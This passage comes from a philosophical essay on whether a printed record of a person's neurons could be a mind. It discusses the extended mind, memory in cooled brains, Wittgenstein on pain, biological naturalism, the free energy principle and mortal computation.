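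It is also unclear how a brain gets original meaning. Causal connections to the world are part of the answer, but the word "gold" is causally connected to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to gold. Müller argues that if the mind computes with symbols that already mean something, the meaning was there before the computing began, and that if it computes with meaningless symbols, it has no attention, interests or intentions to give them meaning. He concludes that a computationalist has to accept in either case that some meanings are inborn.

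In *How minds can be computational systems*, Rapaport (1998) argues that a sufficiently rich system can interpret itself. Outside things cause some of its symbols through perception, and others are its concepts of those symbols. The system interprets one set by mapping it to the other, and this mapping is also symbol manipulation, so it needs no outside reader. Lerchner agrees that cameras and robot arms can connect symbols to things, so that the system's symbols aren't defined only by other symbols, but he denies that this is enough for experience.

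If Rapaport is right, a computer that ran Anna's brain and had something to see and hear with might have its own thoughts about Paris. The books wouldn't, whether he is right or wrong. The printer could add a volume listing which patterns of numbers go with Paris, but someone would still have to look the patterns up and understand that volume too.

This dispute matters more for beliefs than for toothaches, since a toothache isn't obviously about anything. Someone who thinks pains don't represent anything can avoid the dispute by arguing that the books represent Anna's pain while her pain represents nothing, so the two can't be the same kind of state.

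### Otto's notebook

Standing states such as beliefs offer the best case for counting ink as part of a mind, because they can persist while nothing happens. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He looks up the address in the notebook and goes there too.

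Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They don't think this is true of everything a person could look up. Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find things in it and trusts it automatically, and he wrote the entry because he had accepted the information. They also imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin would go there instead, and they say he has a different belief from Otto's, although the difference lies outside his head.

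If they are right, ink can help to constitute a mental state, and critics of the books can't simply say that paper is the wrong sort of thing. But the belief is Otto's, and it exists because he uses the notebook in a certain way, whereas according to P2 the numbers are enough by themselves. If Otto died and someone put the notebook on a shelf, nobody would think that the shelf now held a belief about the museum. Anna's record wouldn't count as an extra memory for her while she was alive, because with 86 million books for each second, she could hardly look anything up in time to use it.

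Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think that Clark and Chalmers are wrong even about Otto. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of confusing coupling with constitution. A thing can affect someone's thinking at every step without being part of it. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also hold that thinking requires original meaning, and that the words in Otto's notebook have meaning only by convention.

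Clark replied that the joke would work just as well against neurons. No neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks that there is a spiral in front of it, yet such neurons are part of the system that sees. He claimed that Otto and the notebook together have the belief, so it is no objection that the notebook alone has none.

Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling isn't sufficient, but Clark and Chalmers also relied on what the notebook entry does for Otto, and someone who accepts functionalism about beliefs should find that hard to resist. People who doubt functionalism can treat the notebook as a very good aid to a poor memory. Neither position supports the claim that a book of numbers could be a person, because both sides agree that the notebook believes nothing on its own. Clark and Chalmers also don't extend the argument to experiences such as toothaches, which they allow may depend only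 on what goes on inside a person.

### Memories in a cold brain

A human brain can come close to being a store of static data. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient and stop the heart, so that blood no longer circulates. In a 2001 study, Mark Stecker and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity in 109 patients during cooling, using the temperature at the back of the nose to estimate brain temperature. Bursts of activity separated by flat stretches appeared at an average of 24.4 °C. The recordings went completely flat at an average of 17.8 °C, though this varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 4 °C.

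The study measured electrical signals and didn't test what the patients remembered. But people who recover well from operations of this kind wake up knowing their names, their families, their language and where they live, though some have lasting problems with memory or concentration. Their memories must have survived in something that doesn't depend on continuous firing, and the obvious candidate is the brain's structure, including the strengths of its synapses.

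This is good evidence against the view that a person's memories exist only while the neurons keep signalling. It doesn't prove that every neuron was silent, because electrodes on the scalp can miss weak or deep activity. It also doesn't show whether a patient at 17 °C still *believes* that Paris is in France, or only has what it takes to believe it again later. Functionalists could say either. Like the sleeping Anna, the patient could later give the right answer, but Anna needed only a nudge, while the patient would have to be warmed up.

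Most importantly, the evidence concerns standing states rather than experiences such as pain. Hardly anyone would say that an anaesthetised patient with a flat brain recording and no blood flow has a toothache. If an inactive arrangement of real synapses isn't enough for a toothache, there is even less reason to attribute one to a printed list of their strengths.

The list does not hold Anna's memories as her cold brain does. When the surgeons warm her up, the same synapses that stored her knowledge of Paris carry the signals that let her answer a question about it. The ink would never carry those signals. Engineers could use it as a plan for building new synapses, and the person who woke up might remember everything, but the plan would not have been a memory in the meantime. Similarly, if the last musician who knows a tune by heart dies and somebody later learns it from the score, there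 was a period in which the tune was on paper and nobody remembered it.

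## Why only living beings might have minds

A brain at 17 °C can recover because it belongs to someone who is still alive. Anna's books were never alive, and some philosophers think they therefore couldn't be a person. If only living beings have minds, a computer couldn't be a person either.

Two arguments lead to the view that only living beings can have minds. According to the conceptual argument, the claim that a book is in pain makes no sense. According to the biological argument, the claim makes sense but is false, because experiences depend on what organisms do to stay alive.

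### Does it make sense to say that a book is in pain?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that we can say that something has sensations, sees, is deaf or is conscious only if it is a living human being or resembles or behaves like one (§281). Soon afterwards, he asked the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. He wondered how anyone could get the idea of ascribing a sensation to a thing, and added that one might as well ascribe it to a number. He wrote that this difficulty vanishes when we look at a wriggling fly.

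People learn the word "pain" from cases in which somebody falls over, cries and wants comfort. The word can also apply to a wriggling fly, but a stone shows no such behavior, and neither do Anna's books. The books don't flinch when a reader tears out a page, and nothing anyone did to them would count as relieving pain.

On this view "the book is in pain" is senseless, like "Tuesday is heavier than seven", and so is "the book is not in pain". A follower of Wittgenstein therefore can't reject the book argument by calling its conclusion obviously false. They have to say that the argument stops making sense at P1, which treats mental states as something any object might have.

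In 2003 the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker used §281 to criticize neuroscientists who write that a part of the brain believes, decides or interprets something. They called this the mereological fallacy, the mistake of attributing to a part what applies only to the whole. On their view, Anna has the toothache, and saying that her brain has it is like saying that a plane's engines fly. If they are right, her books describe something that never had a toothache.

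*Search the soul, boggle the mind* (2007), a review in Times Higher Education, makes the same complaint about *I Am a Strange Loop*, in which Hofstadter explains the self as a pattern in the brain that refers to itself. The reviewer says that living creatures, not brains, think and feel, and calls it "meaningless" to imply that abstract psychological patterns can act, feel or love. This objection would also rule out Moravec's idea that Anna's toothache belongs to a mathematical structure.

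The reviewer adds that living creatures without ears, eyes, noses and the like would be no more conscious than creatures without brains. Taken literally, this is false. Someone who can't see, hear or smell can still have a toothache, but nobody without a brain can. So the brain has a special role in experience, which a rule about which words go with which subjects doesn't explain.

### Whether words can settle it

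Daniel Dennett answered Bennett and Hacker in "Philosophy as Naive Anthropology" (2007). He agreed that no part of a brain believes anything in the way a person does, and pointed out that he had drawn a similar distinction in 1969. But he thought that parts of the brain do things similar enough to guessing and deciding that scientists benefit from extending those words to them, and that only the results can show whether this helps. He also complained that Bennett and Hacker had relied on their own sense of what one can say without studying how people actually talk.

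Dennett could appeal to §281 as well, because it covers whatever *behaves like* a living human being. A robot that winced, complained and asked for a dentist would behave like one, whatever was inside it. So Wittgenstein's remark doesn't limit minds to living things. It does count against Anna's books having minds, since they don't behave like anybody. Dennett's defence of stretching words doesn't help here, because nothing in a closed book is slightly like guessing.

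The philosopher Paul Ziff had argued that robots can't literally have feelings because they aren't alive. In 1964, Putnam imagined a robot called Oscar, whose psychology has the same structure as a person's, and argued that no rule of English settles whether Oscar is conscious. He thought the question calls for a decision rather than a discovery. He preferred to count Oscar as conscious, because treating him differently for having hard parts instead of soft ones seemed as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

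Putnam is persuasive about old usage. English speakers once called whales fish, and this didn't show that whales have gills. It is much harder to believe that a decision could settle whether Oscar has a toothache, because our choice of words wouldn't change whether he feels pain. Seth assumes that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, and that social or linguistic agreement doesn't determine it.

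If Seth is right, the conceptual argument can't show that the books feel nothing, but anyone who says that they do feel something still has to explain that claim. When Anna has a toothache, she winces, complains and wants it to stop. The books only contain some printed numbers that match her neurons, and it isn't clear why anyone should call that a "toothache".

### What a living body does

The biological argument starts from metabolism, the chemistry by which a body breaks down food for energy and materials. Anna's brain uses 20 watts, or the energy in about 110 grams of glucose a day. Seth cites evidence that metabolism not only powers neurons but is also closely involved in what they do. In a 2023 study, Chintaluri and Vogels found that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A spike that Anna's books record as a signal may therefore also have helped protect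 the neuron that fired it.

Another example from Bishop and Nasuto is ATP, the molecule that powers the pumps a neuron needs in order to fire. Outside the cell, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which mostly inhibits firing. A neuron's behaviour therefore depends partly on how much energy the surrounding tissue has been using.

These findings show that a list of spikes leaves out some causes, but the printer could add a number for adenosine. Seth discusses a bolder claim by the biochemist Nick Lane, who thinks the physical basis of feeling lies in the electrical potentials that metabolism maintains across membranes, even in bacteria, because these potentials reflect how the whole cell is doing in its surroundings. Lane also proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. That would link experience with metabolism, but experience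 could still be a computation that metabolism powers, as electricity powers a computer program.

Living things also maintain themselves. A cell makes its own membrane and the enzymes that build it, and replaces both as they wear out. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which produces cars but not itself.

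Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) explains how self-maintenance might bear on the mind. A bacterium swims towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium has to take in energy to go on existing. So some things are good or bad for a bacterium, whether or not anyone is there to judge them. Thompson doubted that a single cell has experiences. He thought that minds develop from an organization that is already present in the simplest living things and that a thermometer lacks.

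Regulation of the body connects the argument to feeling. Seth accepts predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and reduces the errors in its predictions. Suppose Anna's brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and the signals indicate 36.2 °C. Her brain could remove the 0.8 °C error by changing the prediction, as brains do when finding out what is there. Or it could keep the prediction and make her shiver until the signals match.

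Seth thinks this difference helps explain why experiences differ in character. When we see a table, we experience an object in a particular place. Fear feels bad and contentment feels good, and he connects these feelings with predictions that serve to keep the body within safe limits.

But a thermostat also keeps the temperature near a target, and hardly anyone thinks it feels cold. Seth answers that an organism regulates itself at every level, down to the smallest. The neurons that help keep Anna warm also keep themselves intact, whereas the thermostat's plastic case would last just as well if the thermostat stopped working.

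The risk of death comes in because there are, as Seth puts it, "many more ways of being mush than there are of being alive". To survive, Anna has to stay in a small range of states. The free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes this mathematically. If *p*(*s*) is how probable a sensory state *s* is for a creature like Anna, the surprise of that state is −ln *p*(*s*). A state with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.0001 has a surprise of 9.2. Anna's brain can't measure her average surprise directly, but it can reduce another quantity, the variational free energy *F*, which is never smaller than the surprise:

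*F* ≥ −ln *p*(*s*)

Keeping *F* low tends to keep her in the states in which creatures like her survive. With some further assumptions, *F* can stand for the prediction errors in Seth's account of perception. He suggests that staying alive and perceiving are therefore, in some physical sense, the same process.

This is the most speculative part of Seth's case, and he says people still dispute what the supposed equivalence means. The inequality holds for any system with a suitable model of its inputs, including a program that predicts the readings of a weather station. So the mathematics alone can't show that only organisms feel. Seth also has to claim that in living things the process is continuous, physical and inseparable from metabolism, and that an algorithm copies only its outline.

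### From Searle to Block

Searle named his view "biological naturalism," but it doesn't restrict minds to living things. He held that neurons cause conscious states, and that these states are features of the brain as a whole, much as liquidity is a feature of water but not of individual molecules. Ink on paper lacks the causal powers he thought a mind requires, but a lifeless machine might have them.

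Seth uses the same name for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He distinguishes two versions. On the more modest one, we can understand human experience only if we keep in mind that we are living organisms, which could be true even if lifeless things could also have experiences of some kind. On the stronger one, consciousness itself depends on life, which would exclude the books. Neither version requires carbon, because living things might be made of other materials.

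Ned Block, who analysed the lookup table, asks the narrower question of whether the computations that go with consciousness must be carried out by a particular kind of thing in his paper "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he distinguished a *role*, such as adding two numbers, from its *realizer*, the thing that carries it out.

He compares consciousness with freezing, which no computer does just by carrying out the right computations, and with reasoning, which a computer arguably does that way. He thinks we don't know which of the two consciousness resembles.

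Block claims less than Seth. He calls a biological condition for consciousness "equally plausible" and says he has no really strong evidence for it. He also cares more about mechanisms than materials. Neurons work by moving certain ions, and he allows that a device with similar mechanisms might use other ions, or perhaps silicon. He told Carroll that Seth emphasizes the material itself, but this overstates their disagreement, since Seth also allows for life without carbon. A clearer difference is that Block doesn't require the mechanisms to belong to something that keeps itself alive.

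In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar classes Block as an organicist, someone who thinks that a mind like ours requires a biological organism. Block's position in the interview is weaker. Pelczar also quotes a tweet in which Block says that in the only systems we can be sure are sentient, electrical signals turn into chemical ones and back again, and that it would be foolish to suppose this is unimportant. This is a reason to take the chemistry seriously, but those systems share many other features, such as having grown from a single cell.

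### Having something at stake

Bishop and Nasuto defend a stronger view, which they call metabolic physicalism. They argue that hunger causes an animal to look for food and also matters to the animal, because it will die if it stays hungry for too long. A robot with excellent sensors may behave as if it were hungry, but it has no interest in its own survival.

They support this with a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with living rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's surroundings and sent commands to its motors. The system showed no sign of independent agency or understanding, and Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough unless the whole system maintains itself. The experiment doesn't really establish this. A culture in a dish is much smaller and simpler than a rat's brain, so the missing body may not explain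 the result. It is also unclear how the culture could have shown that it felt anything.

Bishop and Nasuto then try to draw a sharp line between organisms and machines. The biologist Robert Rosen proposed that an organism is closed to efficient causation, which means roughly that everything that does the producing inside it is also produced inside it. Bishop and Nasuto cite a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that a system either has this closure or lacks it. If so, adding parts to a machine never brings it gradually closer to being alive.

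Suppose Anna has a pacemaker. Her body didn't make it and can't repair it, but she still gets toothaches. Bishop and Nasuto can reply that the pacemaker isn't part of the network that has to be closed. But then someone has to decide where the organism ends, and one of their own objections to computation was that an observer has to choose the system's boundaries. If that choice doesn't make life a matter of interpretation, it isn't obvious why it should make computation one.

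They also object that "the right causal organization" picks out an abstract type, but so does "self-maintaining metabolism". They reply that they are identifying each experience with a particular physical process, rather than one type with another. This avoids the inconsistency but leaves open which physical processes are experiences. To settle that, they would have to say what those processes have in common.

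### Exactly what the claim is

Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, helps to make the biological claim precise. He wants to identify the link between life and consciousness on which the possibility of conscious AI depends, and he doesn't argue that the link exists. Three of the theses he compares are:

- Biological reductionism: every experience is identical with a biological state.
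- Biological supervenience: every experience has a biological base, a biological state that is enough for the experience under the laws of nature.
- The biological requirement: under the laws of nature, nothing has an experience unless it has a biological state.

The biological requirement is the weakest of the three, since the other two imply it. It allows the basis of an experience to be partly biological and partly something else, such as a relation between a brain and the object it perceives. It also allows experience to depend entirely on functional organization, so long as only living tissue can have that organization. Pelczar attributes a view like this to the philosopher Rosa Cao. One of Cao's examples, which Seth repeats, is nitric oxide. This chemical messenger passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

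Saad's thesis differs from Wittgenstein's because it includes the phrase "under the laws of nature". The biological requirement could be true even if a book could be in pain in a universe with different laws. On Saad's thesis, then, "the book is in pain" is intelligible but happens to be false.

Anna's closed books don't meet the requirement, because they have no biological states. The rule book is a harder case. While somebody is working through it, the system of reader and book includes a living person, so in one sense the system has biological states. Saad's requirement alone therefore doesn't rule out that this system has Anna's toothache.

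Someone who wants to exclude the book could add that the biological states must help produce the experience. But if anything produces the experience, the reader's biological states help, because the reader needs a living brain to write the next sheet. Someone could instead require that the biological states belong to whoever has the experience. They would then need a way to tell whose states they are, and according to the systems reply, the states belong to the whole room.

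### What it takes to live a life

The book argument concludes that a stack of books is a person *living a life*, which is more than having a few experiences. This sounds more plausible than it is because "life" can also mean a biography. James Boswell's *Life of Johnson* is a written account of the life Johnson lived.

A living person has needs. Anna will die within days if she has nothing to drink. We might say that her books need a dry room, but only because somebody wants to read them. Anna needs water whether or not anyone wants her to survive.

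She also acts. When she is thirsty, she reaches for a glass because she wants a drink and thinks there is water in it. The books contain numbers for the neurons that moved her arm. But if a volume falls off the shelf, the fall is something that happens to it, not something explained by what the book wants or believes.

Her future is open, at least in the sense that it depends on what she does. If she sees a dentist in February, she may avoid the toothache in March. This can be true even if the laws of nature fix everything in advance, because they would do so through her decision. But the printer can't finish the record until she is dead, and a reader who learns about the toothache from the volume for March can't prevent it.

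Finally, things can go well or badly for Anna. The toothache is bad for her, and the evening at the theatre is good for her. But the pages that record the toothache are no worse for the books than the pages that record the play. It is hard to see how even a fire could be bad for the books, though it would be a loss to historians.

Somebody who thinks that the data are enough will say that we should look for Anna's life in what the numbers make up, where she gets thirsty, reaches for the glass and enjoys the play. But every biography contains needs and actions in this sense. The defender has to show that the books contain them in a way that Boswell's biography of Johnson doesn't, and can't do that by assuming that somebody in the books is already thirsty.

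### Printing the metabolism

A defender of the books might reply that if Anna's body matters to her experiences, extra volumes could describe it too. They could give the amount of glucose in each cell, the state of every membrane and the rate at which each enzyme works.

That would make the stack much taller but no more alive. Paper is largely cellulose, a chain of glucose units, so a volume holds about as much energy as the same weight of sugar. But the book can't use that energy, and a page that gives the amount of glucose in a neuron doesn't supply the neuron with any. The books, like the nurse's chart, can at most describe a process, whichever one the biological argument picks out.

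A running simulation is harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks that life is a kind of organization could say that the simulated cells maintain themselves, since they repair their simulated membranes. Seth would presumably answer that the computer doesn't maintain itself, because its chips would be in the same condition if the simulated cells all died.

Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, tries to show that the computational theory itself rules out ordinary programs. The argument uses a distinction from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. An immortal computation can outlive its hardware, because another machine of the right type can run it. A mortal computation depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and dies with it. Kleiner argues roughly as follows:

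1. If the computational theory is true, there is some computation that everything capable of pain can carry out.
2. Some animals can feel pain, but nobody can program them, because they can't carry out the basic instructions of a processor.
3. Anything that can carry out a program can also carry out the basic instructions that make it up.
4. So the computation for pain isn't a program. Programmers can write a program for any Turing computation, so it isn't a Turing computation either. It must be mortal.

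If this argument were right, Anna's toothache would be tied to her own neurons, and the printer could copy only what could be separated from them. But Turing's wheel is a counterexample to the third step. A laptop can run a program for the three-state machine. The wheel implements the same machine, yet it can't carry out the laptop's basic instructions.

Kleiner might reply that the wheel and the laptop carry out different computations, because the laptop takes many smaller steps. But if such differences count, the argument's first step becomes hard to believe, because mice, octopuses and people would all have to go through exactly the same small steps whenever they were in pain. Kleiner also grants that an immortal computation might be able to realize a mortal one, in which case ordinary computers could still be conscious.

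Seth gives a more practical reason to think that the brain's computations, if it performs any, are mortal. To keep software separate from hardware, a computer must constantly correct errors so that every 1 stays a 1, and this uses energy. Brains use very little energy, so they probably don't work this way. This is some evidence about how brains compute, but it doesn't show that a less efficient machine would feel nothing.

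### Life without feeling, and feeling without life

Being alive isn't enough for experience. Under a general anaesthetic, Anna's cells go on using glucose and her kidneys go on filtering her blood, but she feels nothing. Bishop and Nasuto describe a single-celled organism, *Stentor coeruleus*, that gradually stops contracting when something touches it repeatedly. It learns without a nervous system, but that doesn't show that it feels the touch. Seth accepts that some living things may have no experiences, so he needs a further condition to distinguish Anna awake from Anna under anaesthetic. The obvious candidates concern how her neurons affect one another, and a computationalist would consider those too.

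Nobody has a clear example of experience without life. But someone who depends on a ventilator and a dialysis machine can be awake and in pain, so experience doesn't require a body that does all its own regulation. Seth can answer that the person's neurons still maintain themselves. That may be what matters, but nobody can test it by stopping living neurons from maintaining themselves, because they would die and stop signalling.

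The thought experiment of gradually replacing neurons with silicon chips was supposed to get round this problem. But Seth notes Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion, since if the material does matter, the person's experience would change as the neurons were replaced. Seth also doubts that chips could do everything neurons do, so the person might not even behave as before.

Bishop and Nasuto report a related argument by Ganesh. Every creature we know to be conscious has both the right physical make-up and the supposed computation, and we can't measure consciousness directly to find out which of them matters. Ganesh uses this to explain why people adopt the computational theory without good evidence. It is equally a problem for anyone who is sure that life is what matters.

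### Why the argument also excludes robots

Imagine a robot that finds its own electricity, avoids damage and will stop for good if its battery runs flat, so its future depends on what it does. Bishop and Nasuto would still deny that it has a mind, because engineers made its parts and the robot can't renew them. They object to how the robot works rather than to its being artificial, and they leave open the possibility of an artificial system that does maintain itself.

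A theory can deny that Anna's books have minds without any of this. Pelczar defends one of the most generous forms of functionalism, on which only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters. On this view, a body controlled by an enormous workbook of spreadsheets would have a mind like yours if the workbook's outputs depended on its inputs as your brain's do. A closed book has no outputs, so it has no mind even on Pelczar's theory.

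People who think the spreadsheets could have a mind and people who doubt that any robot could have one can therefore agree that the books don't. So the absurdity of a conscious book gives no special support to the claim that minds must be biological. Someone who wants to exclude robots needs evidence about bodies, and Lane's proposal about anaesthetics may be the nearest thing to a test. If a drug ended Anna's toothache by acting on her mitochondria, while her neurons went on exchanging exactly the same signals, that would be strong evidence against the computational theory. But the same signals would reach her mouth, so she would go on complaining about her tooth, and her doctors would conclude that the drug hadn't worked.
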